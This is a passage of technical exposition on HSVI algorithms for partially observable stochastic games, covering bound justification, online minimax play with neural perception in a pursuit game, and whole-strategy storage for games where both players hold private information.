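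The algorithm can safely discard a vector if it keeps another that is at least as high in every state. Player 1 can then use the kept vector wherever a continuation would have used the discarded one.

The upper bound is always min-justified. It starts from a game in which player 1 sees everything, and taking that information away cannot raise the stage value above the bound. When HSVI adds a point at some belief, it sets the point's height to the stage value there. Lowering the bound never raises the stage values, so the older points still satisfy the condition. Convexity and the limit on the bound's slope extend the condition to all other beliefs.

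If HSVI stops when its upper and lower bounds at the initial belief are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, player 1 has a strategy that guarantees at least the lower bound, and player 2 has one that holds player 1 to at most the upper bound. Neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching strategy alone, so the two strategies form an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. If HSVI stops earlier, both guarantees still hold, but the bounds are further apart.

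### Online play with neural perception

*HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2024) extends both procedures to the games with continuous states and neural perception introduced earlier. The method computes the HSVI bounds before play. During play, each player solves one linear program per stage.

Poker programs that use continual resolving have to estimate what the opponent could have earned in each private situation. That estimate would be intractable with continuous states, so Yan and colleagues use the lower bound from HSVI instead. Player 1's belief is a finite list of weighted possible states, and the size of the linear program grows in proportion to the list's length.

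Player 1 can't check a promise in infinitely many states, so the program checks it only in the states on the list. This is safe only if the true state is always on the list. In sequential matching pennies, for example, if player 1 assumed that player 2 always picks heads, the list would contain only the state where the coin shows heads. Always guessing heads would keep the promise in that state, but player 2 could win by picking tails.

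Yan and colleagues avoid this by having player 1 assume that player 2 chooses uniformly among all actions. Every action then has positive probability, so the true state always stays on the list. In the original method for finite games, the update could remove the true state or even leave the belief empty. But with the uniform assumption, the list can become long and the linear programs large. Yan and colleagues plan to try more selective assumptions about player 2.

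Player 2 keeps an "inferred belief", the belief player 1 would have if they knew player 2's stage strategies. It can differ from player 1's actual belief, because player 1 assumes uniform play. If the HSVI bounds are within $\varepsilon$ of each other at the initial belief, the method guarantees player 1 at least the game's value minus $\varepsilon$, and player 2 can use it to hold player 1 to at most the value plus $\varepsilon$. Player 2's strategy does not fully exploit player 1's mistakes.

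The test was a pursuit game with a reward of 100 for capture and a discount factor of 0.7. The pursuer learns from its neural network only which of nine grid cells it is in, and it does not see the evader. The evader sees everything. Within a two-hour limit, HSVI computed lower and upper bounds of 5.07 and 6.07 on the game's value at the initial belief. For comparison, a guaranteed capture in the ninth stage would be worth 5.76.

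In the resulting play, the pursuer tended to move towards possible evader positions where the lower bound was high. The two players' lists of possible states did not always match, which the theory allows. The demonstration covers a single game and does not compare the method with others, so the case for the method rests mainly on its proofs.

### When neither player knows the other's past strategy

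In games where both players have private information, player 2 no longer has the advantage of knowing the correct belief, because an occupancy state depends on both players' past strategies and each player knows only their own.

Delage and colleagues illustrate this with sequential matching pennies with the roles reversed, so player 1 now hides a coin and player 2 guesses, with player 1 still winning if the two sides match. If player 1 chooses heads or tails with equal probability, every guess by player 2 has an expected payoff of 0 at the resulting occupancy state, so always guessing heads is optimal from there on. Delage and colleagues call such a choice locally consistent. It is not globally consistent, meaning that it is not part of an equilibrium of the whole game, because player 1 could switch to always choosing heads and win every time. Combining optimal decision rules from separate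 stages can therefore produce a strategy that the opponent can exploit.

Their version of HSVI avoids this by storing whole strategies. Each entry in player 2's list contains:

- a decision rule for the current stage;
- a probability distribution over entries for the next stage;
- an upper bound on what player 1 can still earn after each of player 1's private histories.

To follow an entry, player 2 uses the entry's decision rule, draws an entry for the next stage from the entry's distribution, and repeats this until the game ends. Player 1's list has the same structure, with lower bounds instead of upper ones.

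In the reversed game, the list might contain "guess heads" and "guess tails". Against the first, player 1 earns 1 after choosing heads and −1 after choosing tails. Against the second, the payoffs are swapped, so player 1 can exploit either strategy alone. But the linear program at the first stage finds the mixture that minimizes player 1's best payoff, which gives each strategy a weight of 1/2. Player 1 then earns 0 whichever side they choose. The calculation is safe because it allows player 1 to change their first-stage choice, which the second-stage solution took as given.

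Neither player has a private history at the start of the game, so the bound on a complete strategy is a single number. Player 2 chooses the strategy with the lowest upper bound, and player 1 chooses the one with the highest lower bound. If these two bounds differ by at most $\epsilon$, the strategies form an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium. In the experiments, the strategies often did better against a best-responding opponent than their bounds guaranteed.

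Continual resolving handles the same problem during play. In poker, it adds constraints to the rest of the game. These constraints, called gadgets, represent the opponent's possible earlier deviations and their values. Player 1's promise serves the same purpose in one-sided games. According to Delage and colleagues, resolving also has to prepare for private histories that the assumed strategies would never produce. Their method can leave these histories out, which makes each stage problem smaller, but it has to compute and store complete strategies before play begins.

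Programs such as DeepStack look only a limited number of stages ahead and use neural networks to estimate the values beyond that point. These values are not unique, because different equilibria can assign different payoffs to the same private history even though the game as a whole has only one value. The vectors in HSVI avoid this ambiguity because each describes the best replies to one strategy. Delage and colleagues suggest that HSVI could replace the solver inside continual resolving, but leave this for future work.
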